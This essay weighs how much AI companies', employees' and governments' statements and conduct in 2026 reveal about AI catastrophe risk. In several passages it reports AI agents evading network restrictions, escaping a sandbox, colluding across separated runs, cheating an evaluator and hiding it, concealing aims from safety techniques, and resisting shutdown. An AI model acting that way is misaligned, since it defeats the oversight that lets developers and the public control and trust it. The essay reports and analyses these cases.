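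For the first, he cites AI Impacts' survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and several individuals. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Bengio began campaigning the same year and said he regretted his life's work. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, and later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance of doom at about 80%.

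This refutes the idea that companies created the worry, but the people on the list are less independent than they look. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which was true of Hinton only after he resigned from one. Christiano and Amodei were OpenAI's entire safety team in mid-2017, so their views aren't fully independent of each other. The people who left are also a selected group, because a researcher who leaves an AI company feeling reassured has no reason to announce it. Bengio's opinion is better evidence because he had spent his career in universities and turned against work that had made him famous.

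If outsiders also say AI is dangerous, a forecaster can rely on them for that general claim without having to judge the company heads' motives. The company heads' statements then add only what outsiders can't know, mainly how unreleased models behave and how fast they are improving, and agreement from Hinton or Bengio can't verify those statements.

Alexander's second argument is right about Altman's post of February 2015, which is as stark as anything he has said since, but it overstates the case for Amodei. In 2013 Amodei discussed the end of the world with people who feared it, but he told them that their examples were implausible and that unsafe AIs might well fail to work. His warnings in 2026 are much stronger. He may have become more worried because AI became more powerful, which is what he says, or partly because worry had become useful to him. His views in 2013 can't settle this,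 because the question is why they changed.

One would also expect the founders of these companies to have worried about AI early on, whether or not their later statements are biased. OpenAI began as an attempt to develop AI safely, and some of its staff left to start Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough. People who feared AI were therefore more likely than others to end up running an AI company. Their fear came before their financial interest, but that interest could still affect which dangers they stress, which remedies they favour and how much risk they think acceptable.

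The third argument is that such a plot would serve the plotters badly. An executive who says his product may escape control invites the government to block it, gives customers a reason to hesitate and, in 2026, annoys the president. It would be safer to tell investors about cures for diseases, as Amodei did in his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*.

The stock market's reaction suggests that the warnings were less costly than this implies. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, on the news of Amodei's November plan. Investors may have liked the prospect of rules that suited Anthropic, or been relieved that the company was imposing a wait of only 14 days on itself. They may also have been responding to Anthropic's disclosure the same day that its unreleased models had found a new way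 to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. One morning's trading in a volatile new stock can't separate these explanations, but it is hard to argue that the warnings were a commercial mistake.

Alexander's three arguments succeed against the theory that AI companies' warnings are a conspiracy to boost share prices, but he names nobody who holds the theory in that form. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, and Shoker and Burke describe companies taking advantage of a real debate. Alexander's arguments don't refute their claims, because a person can believe a warning and still choose its timing, wording and proposed remedy with his company's interests in mind.

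### Pressure to sound less worried

AI company leaders also have strong reasons to understate the risk, though most discussion of their motives assumes that they exaggerate it. Investors want to hear about growth. Lawyers know that a written admission may come up in court, which is more pressing now that AI agents have broken into real companies' systems. Politicians can punish a firm that embarrasses them, and Sacks has called the people who warn of catastrophe a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

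Both Altman and Amodei have shown signs of such pressure. Altman stopped mentioning extinction in his speeches as his company grew, and at the Senate in 2023 another witness had to prompt him to name his worst fear. Amodei's 2024 essay on the benefits of AI partly responded to his reputation as a doomer. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei seems obliged to open with AI's great promise and asserts without argument that everything will turn out well if people do their jobs.

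Employees appear more worried than their employers. VandeHei and Allen, citing reporting by their colleague Madison Mills, write that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this but still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Staff who talk to reporters are probably more anxious than those who don't. Still, they see much the same models as the executives do and have less to lose by speaking frankly, at least anonymously, so the difference suggests that the companies' official statements are milder than the views held inside them.

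These pressures affect different people at different times, so they do not simply cancel the incentive to exaggerate. A reader who knows only that a leader is biased cannot tell whether he is overstating or understating the risk. Huang has both financial and political reasons to reassure people. In 2026, Amodei had reasons to raise the alarm, because he wanted to recruit staff and to see rules introduced, but his investors and the White House favoured calm.

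### The belief that one's own company is the safe one

Amodei justifies building a technology he fears by arguing, in his November essay, that a careful company like Anthropic could leave the world in less danger from AI than if nobody had founded it. It would invent safety methods that others could copy and show them that a cautious company can succeed. He says this works better if the company is in the lead, but admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to think that AI could not be built safely.

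The argument may be correct, but it is also the one that someone in his position would most like to be true, because it makes commercial success a safety measure. He has to compare the real world with one without Anthropic, which nobody can observe, and psychologists find that motivated reasoning is easiest when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's founders believed something similar about themselves in 2015. Anthropic's founders later decided that they had been wrong, and then started a company on the same reasoning. If the heads of several competing companies each think theirs is the safest, at most one of them is right.

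This belief also affects who becomes a chief executive. Among people who fear AI, those who think they can manage the danger tend to start companies, while the others tend to go into universities, nonprofits or protest. A survey of company heads would therefore leave out most people who fear AI and doubt they can manage the danger. It would also leave out those who think the danger is too small to need special care, except at companies like Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders chose AI for other reasons.

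The founders of the frontier companies have an interest in calling the risk "serious but manageable", because that justifies carrying on. If the risk were negligible, a careful company would have no special value, and if it were overwhelming, the company ought to close. An executive could say "serious but manageable" in good conscience whether they privately put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or 20%, so a forecaster can learn little from it except that the speaker doesn't think the danger is zero. The claim that the risk is manageable needs the most independent support, because the case for the speaker's company depends on it.

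## What companies and their staff do when it costs them

Companies and their staff give something up when they stop a training run, hold back a product or resign, whereas an executive loses nothing by calling the risk from AI serious but manageable. Their actions can therefore be a check on what they say. But a sacrifice is evidence of a belief only if people without that belief would be less likely to make it, and most of the sacrifices made in 2026 had more than one possible motive.

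### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI stopped its staff from using a model built to work on one task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in ways the company's usual tests had missed. The break-in at Hugging Face came to light the same month, and in August OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be capable of critical cyberattacks.

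OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also delayed many other jobs while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. If the paused models would eventually bring in $10 billion a year (an invented number), a two-week delay would put off about $385 million in revenue. The real loss was probably smaller, because the chips could do other work in the meantime, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and customer products continued.

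OpenAI had reasons to pause even if it did not fear catastrophe. Its models had just hacked another firm, and a second break-in could have led to lawsuits. Lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Keeping staff may have been another motive. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If he is right, the pause is better evidence of what OpenAI's researchers believe than of what Sam Altman believes.

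The second pause stopped more work. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped that run, then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Work resumed on 1 October.

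Suppose a company that takes catastrophe seriously would pause after an incident like these with probability 0.9, and one that fears only lawsuits and resignations would pause with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who began at 50% should move to 60% that the company takes catastrophe seriously. A long pause without an incident would be much stronger evidence. If the probabilities of such a pause were 0.2 and 0.02, the same reader would move to 91%. All of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed an incident or an alarming test result.

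Anthropic, which has the more cautious reputation, was slower to stop. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The AI researcher Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by late September both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning. But in November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Dario Amodei had asked for a slowdown across the industry, and a company can't change course in a few weeks, but Anthropic's own pace is still the most direct measure of its conduct.

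### Models held back

Anthropic first gave Mythos, its best model at hacking, only to partners, who used it to find and close security holes. It released a safer version in June, and an executive called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI delayed Astra in August, and in late September it said it was holding back an even more powerful model.

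Holding back a model that customers want probably costs a company more than a two-week pause. But a company that sold a powerful hacking tool would risk lawsuits and a government ban, so it has a reason to hold the model back whatever it thinks about extinction. It can also keep using the withheld model for its own research. Withholding a model is therefore good evidence that a company thinks the model could help criminals. It does little about the danger from models used inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in OpenAI's internal tests.

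Anthropic took its costliest stand in February 2026, when it refused terms that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose. It objected that this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A company that cared only about revenue would almost certainly have agreed to the government's terms. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will lose money for a principle, but a person could hold that principle and still think an AI takeover is fantasy.

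### How much goes to safety

In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years. The promise didn't cover computing power acquired later, so if the company's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total by 2026. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the research in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

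Outsiders can't make the same comparison for the whole industry, because the leading companies don't publish the share of computing power they give to safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds from one frontier company's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to something other than serving customers. That figure combines safety work with work on making models more capable. Gan assumes a safety share of 5% in the paper's model, based on a worked example rather than any company's accounts. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

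Companies know roughly what they spend on safety and could publish it, so their silence suggests that it is a small share of their spending. This is weak evidence, though, because nobody has agreed what counts as safety. For example, training a model to be honest makes it both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it watches, which is a large, continuing expense. But a company worried only about its models hacking someone else would pay for monitoring too, so the expense doesn't show that OpenAI fears anything worse.

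### Lobbying and election money

A company that sincerely thinks it can't slow down alone should welcome rules that also bind its rivals. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, tested whether AI companies would. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care and a model caused mass harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't fully endorse it. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own AI company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

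OpenAI opposed state AI safety rules in 2024, arguing that they should come from the federal government. Someone who feared catastrophe could agree, but Congress was not close to passing any. OpenAI's opposition is therefore some evidence that its leaders either did not consider the danger urgent or did not want to be bound by the rules.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it but gave up little by doing so, because it was already publishing most of what the law requires. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements instead.

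The cost of political donations is easier to measure. In August 2025 a campaign group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules on AI. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By September, Anthropic was taking in that much revenue in less than three hours, though the donation also made the company powerful enemies.

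OpenAI has since changed its position and now wants mandatory national safety rules. It has also announced support for four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Anthropic's record has flaws too. A draft federal bill that leaked from the company would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than no bill. Both companies support binding rules more readily when they have helped to write them, which is to be expected whether or not they are sincere.

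### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed for its share sale on 26 October 2026. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that such a warning differs from the company's earlier ones because managers are legally liable for what they write in a prospectus.

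Companies are liable mainly for the risks they leave out. Shareholders can sue if a serious risk was omitted and the harm occurs, but nobody sues over a listed hazard that never happens. Lawyers therefore list every hazard they can think of. Amodei had warned of catastrophe for years, so leaving that risk out of the filing would have given future plaintiffs an easy case. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried drafting the warning six weeks before the company filed. A management team that privately thought the danger was nonsense would have included the warning too, so it is weak evidence of what management believes, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

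The length of the list adds little evidence. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and poses no extinction risk, used 50,400.

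Details that a lawyer could not copy from another company's filing are better evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out several. Anthropic says its models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research. It also says they have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, so it may become less able to measure how well those aims match its own. These claims about the present could put investors off, and managers would be liable if they were false.

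The prospectus is also useful evidence of the company's plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and treats the control of AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also reads the filing as showing that Anthropic won't slow down by itself, and that its business depends on using AI to build better AI. Anthropic benefits from looking cautious, so these admissions go against its interests, and the law gives it a reason to make them accurately.

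### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Two months before the prospectus, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of its own models. One part covers misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, that the faults it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. If such misalignment existed anyway, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. It concludes that the risk is low, but concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly as models grow.

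A company that sells models has an obvious reason to reach that conclusion. Anthropic also included a section on the benefits of its own work as a frontier company, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Readers should therefore discount Anthropic's good news, as they would a favourable drug trial funded by the drug's maker.

In October, independent evaluators at METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.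 Examples omitted from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their agreement is a check on its reasoning and adds no new observations of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic removed nothing and they changed no conclusions. METR also depends on AI companies for access, so it has more to lose by criticising them than by agreeing with them. Its criticisms therefore deserve more weight.

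METR had much better access for a second review, of the section on AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the level Anthropic treats as an early warning. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous report.

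This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers. That is plausible, so the redactions aren't a sign of bad news. But they leave the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. METR's word is more credible, because METR sells no models and could publish its main conclusions freely.

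Both reviews cover the models of summer 2026. If the risk was low because those models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic can therefore say without contradiction that its current models are low-risk and that later ones might not be. Cotra doubts that anyone can yet offer a stronger reassurance. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape control, and a model may do well on safety tests because its training taught it to pass them.

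### Three resignations

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years there, so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. He was 75 and already rich, so he gave up little money, but he risked his reputation by warning about the work that had made him famous. He also said that Google had behaved responsibly, which suggests he wasn't acting on a grudge. His departure is good evidence that he believes his own warnings.

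When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. His were worth about $1.7 million, according to the *New York Times*, and made up most of what his family owned. He refused to sign, expecting to lose them, but kept them because OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists exposed it. Few people would make that choice for a belief they didn't hold, though the belief it shows most clearly is that he should be free to criticise OpenAI.

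Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years working on the first stage of training, in which models absorb vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left the industry about seven weeks before Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, and presumably gave up a fortune in future pay and stock. He had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and left saying that neither company was "acting responsibly". His judgement of the companies' conduct is stronger evidence than his forecast that AI could kill everyone by 2030, because he had seen that conduct himself.

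### Employees who speak and stay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that AI might soon automate AI research, with "a real risk" that progress would outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow such research.

Most of them risked very little by signing, because employees were agreeing with their own leaders. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Nobody promised to slow down, and like the extinction statement of 2023, the text gives no probability. The organisers published the number of people who signed but not the number who saw the text and declined, so readers can't work out what share of employees agree.

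The statement does show that concern about losing control extends well beyond Anthropic. Meta's chief scientist signed, although Mark Zuckerberg once called such fears "more hysterical" than valid. Seventy-six signatories also added comments in their own names, and these are more revealing because they chose the words themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" that no company would leave on its own.

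In videos collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research, other current and former employees of AI companies said that their fears were sincere and not marketing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its safety methods work, puts it above 10% within a decade. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he has said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for controlling AI much smarter than people.

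Hubinger's warning goes against his own interest, since he still works for the company he describes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in November 2025 under the name evhub (2025), he also called most current models "pretty well aligned". His warning about later models is more believable because he judges today's models favorably.

### Who is missing

People who resign in protest are nearly always worried, whatever their colleagues think. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and each year 2% of the worried ones resign publicly and none of the others do. Two will resign publicly that year if 100 are worried, and ten if 500 are. A single public resignation therefore doesn't show whether most of the company's researchers are worried.

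Staff who stay are unrepresentative in the opposite direction, because some of the most worried people have left or never applied, and those who remain own shares whose value depends on the company's success. Employees usually need permission to talk to journalists, and they keep it by avoiding remarks that would embarrass their employer, so their public statements are probably milder than their private views.

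A third group can't speak at all. Until 2024, the agreements OpenAI gave departing staff also barred them from revealing that the agreements existed. Former employees' silence is evidence that they are content only if they were free to talk, and outsiders often can't tell whether they were.

### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Many people draw a simple conclusion from all this conduct. Companies keep building AI, so their leaders can't really believe it is so dangerous. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

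1. A company's leader says that AI may well cause a catastrophe. Amodei, for instance, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan reports.
2. The company's work makes the catastrophe more likely.
3. Nobody who believed both of these things would carry on.
4. The leader carries on.

It would follow that the leader does not believe one of the first two premises. Critics usually conclude that he doubts the first, but a leader can sincerely believe in the danger and reject the second. The conclusion also concerns only his beliefs, so to infer that AI is safe, a critic would have to show that his private doubts are well founded.

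Company leaders mostly dispute the second premise, arguing that if one careful firm stopped, less careful firms would take the lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this argument. They say each company can slow only its own work, so a company that paused alone might lose its place without making the world safer. OpenAI has built the same reasoning into its safety rules. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that the company may relax its own standards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

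Whether the reply works depends on probabilities nobody knows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with a careful company in the race. If the chance would be 22% without that company, it would do harm by stopping. If the chance would be 17% without it, because it has sped up all its rivals, it does harm by carrying on.

Money also makes stopping harder. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors who have paid for speed won't let companies slow down. But Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors can refuse to invest more but can't use their votes to make the company race. The founders also chose to make the commitments, which suggests that they never expected to stop for long.

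The third premise is false as it stands, because people often do things they think are dangerous. A founder might accept a 10% risk to cure diseases, or for fame and money. He might also think that leaving would barely change the odds. Founders are mostly people who had already found a reason to build AI despite the danger. If a sincere leader would keep building with probability 0.8 and an insincere one certainly would, the likelihood ratio is 0.8. A reader who thought it 50% likely that a leader was sincere should lower that only to 44% after seeing him keep building.

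Critics have a better argument about what leaders say. A leader who can't stop alone could still say that he would prefer every company to stop, including his own, and that he continues only because others do. Saying so would not give rivals a lead. Amodei has not said this, and he calls a full pause undesirable. Such a statement would be good evidence because it would annoy investors and the White House. Most likely, he believes the danger is real and thinks the benefits are worth some of the risk. That view is coherent, but it differs from wanting to end the race and being unable to.

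Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate how little choice they have. He told Reuters that by pacing, they mean "don't speed up a lot", and that anyone doing something so dangerous should slow down. OpenAI's conduct gives his view some support, since it paused work on its leading models twice in about two months and was still among the leaders afterwards. A year-long pause would be a harder test, but no company has tried one.

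Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026) urged safety-minded staff to quit. Those who stay can make models safer and report what they see, but their presence also helps a company look responsible. If many of them took his advice, evidence from inside the companies would change even if the danger did not. For example, if 60 members of a 100-person team were worried and 40 of those 60 left, a survey of the remaining staff would show that 33% were worried, down from 60%.

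## What governments say, assess and do

No government has a single view of AI risk. People often ask what "the government" thinks because it can test models that the public hasn't seen, read secret intelligence and order a company to stop. But remarks, technical assessments and state action come from different people, who know different things and face different pressures. President Trump, for example, called the danger a hoax on 14 September 2026, three months after his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and 15 days before he signed an accord on AI safety with leading AI companies.

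| | Who produces it | What it draws on | What pressures act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians' remarks | A leader and a few advisers | Briefings, talks with company heads, polls | Elections, growth, rivalry with other states |
| Official assessments | Scientists whom governments choose or employ | Published research, company disclosures, sometimes direct tests | The need to agree, reliance on companies for access, the next budget or mandate |
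| State action | Ministries, regulators and legislatures | Agencies' own evidence, some of it secret | Legal limits, lobbying, the cost to domestic companies |

### Leaders' remarks

According to Constantin, Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction but worried about losing to China, which he said was about a year behind. He hadn't changed his mind by 21 September, when he insisted that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

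His use of the word "hoax" suggests that he would have dismissed the danger whether or not it was real, which gives his remarks a likelihood ratio of about 1. According to Basu, he has also called the Russia investigation, the rising cost of living and climate change hoaxes. Climate scientists' projections proved accurate, so he applies the label even to claims that the evidence supports.

ABC News quotes Trump asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", which he meant as a reason for suspicion. His adviser David Sacks is suspicious for the opposite reason, that regulation would protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. They can't both be right about those companies. If the rules would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, their leaders are acting against their own interests by asking for them, which is strong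 evidence that they are sincere. The request is weak evidence of sincerity if the rules would enrich the companies, but then Trump is wrong that regulation would bankrupt them.

Other leaders sounded more worried. Before a planned meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the European Union called for global rules. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, later proposed his global pact. In July, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

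A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*. But he may have been answering a different claim in Dario Amodei's essay, that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) reported the next day that China, like Europe, was calling for guardrails.

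### Why the incentives do not all point one way

A country's place in the AI race predicts much of what its leaders say. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%, according to a July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. The United States would lose most from a worldwide limit on training, and Europe would lose relatively little. An American president who plays down the danger and a European official who stresses it are both saying what suits their country, so a forecaster should give both statements less weight. A request from an American president for a binding limit on American companies would be much better evidence.

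Leaders also face opposing pressures at home. Stocks slipped on the morning of 14 September, partly because slower AI development would mean fewer orders for chips and data centres, and a president who takes credit for the market has a reason to calm investors. But AI had become a political liability before the November midterm elections, so candidates could gain by sounding worried. Ministers may fear causing panic, as British ministers did over BSE, while officials who want more staff or wider powers have a reason to emphasise the risk. Guterres argued that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments will have. That is a reason to act even if the chance of extinction is tiny, so his urgency reveals little about how likely he thinks extinction is.

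A change of government can also change a country's position when the evidence hasn't become more reassuring. In November 2023 the United States, China, the European Union and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England saying that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". AI became far more capable over the next three years, but the American view changed mainly because voters elected a different president.

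### How official reports deal with disagreement

Governments at the Bletchley meeting also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. People at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies reviewed it, but Bengio's team of independent writers decided what went in.

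The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, said that AI systems were not yet capable enough to permanently escape human control, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working without supervision. It gave no probability of this happening. The first edition, in 2025, had reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw it as "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity" (quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*).

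The UN panel works in a similar way. Its members serve as individuals, and its July report represents "a broad consensus" that does not require every member to endorse every point. Governments did not approve the report's wording, whereas they approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The members wrote that the risk of losing control grows significantly as AI systems gain more freedom to act. They also wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", where "may" is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

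The panel's two chairs were blunter when they spoke for themselves and didn't need the agreement of their 39 colleagues. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". The other chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the risks "too high".

A consensus text can hide both how much its authors disagree and how much their views have changed. Suppose that 10 of a panel's 40 members put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 20 put it at 3% and 10 put it at 30%, and that a sentence needs the support of 36. Only 30 members would accept "at least 1%", and only 30 would accept "at most 10%", so the panel can agree on little more than that catastrophe is possible and that experts differ. Suppose then that 10 of the members at 3% move to 30% after seeing alarming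 new evidence. The average estimate rises from 9% to 16%, but "at least 1%" still has only 30 supporters, so the published sentence stays the same.

A vague sentence about likelihood shouldn't change a reader's view much in either direction. Specific claims about the present are more informative, because a varied group is unlikely to agree on them without good evidence. The UN panel, which includes members from the United States, China and Russia, agreed that AI models may recognise when people are testing them, that models have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

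### The UN panel on the Hugging Face break-in

In September the panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. It describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Nobody directed the individual steps. The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research, so the brief adds an interpretation of the incident but few new observations.

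The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The agents arguably met this definition for a while, but it is much broader than the permanent loss of control that counts as a catastrophe here. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said that this uncertainty was not evidence that AI would stay controllable. It also said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a stronger claim than one incident can support.

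Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the whole approach. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly. They see the incident as a failure of security and oversight, and argue that holding companies liable would deal with it without a contested story about extinction. They also criticise the panel for describing the agents' written reasoning as if it revealed human motives.

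They quote the brief's statement that "no reliable estimate" of the likelihood of extinction and similar outcomes is available, and think the panel uses this apparently neutral position to justify concern. They are right that the sentence supports neither side, since the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't show whether the chance is substantial or small.

Forecasters most need to know whether the same thing would happen again with a more capable model. If careless security was the cause, better security should prevent it. But if OpenAI's training methods tend to produce agents that break rules and hide it, better security may work only until the agents learn to get round it. The panel allowed for both explanations, calling neglected cybersecurity "the default interpretation" and the effects of training the graver concern. Tucker and colleagues give good reasons to blame the company, but these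 don't rule out the training explanation, since a company can be careless with a system that is also hard to control.

### How many separate witnesses

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the first report for several of its main points, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, hosts the first report's staff. All three sources also draw on much of the same research. Counting them as three independent sources would be a milder version of the mistake US intelligence agencies made when they treated repeated reports from one informant about Iraq as separate evidence.

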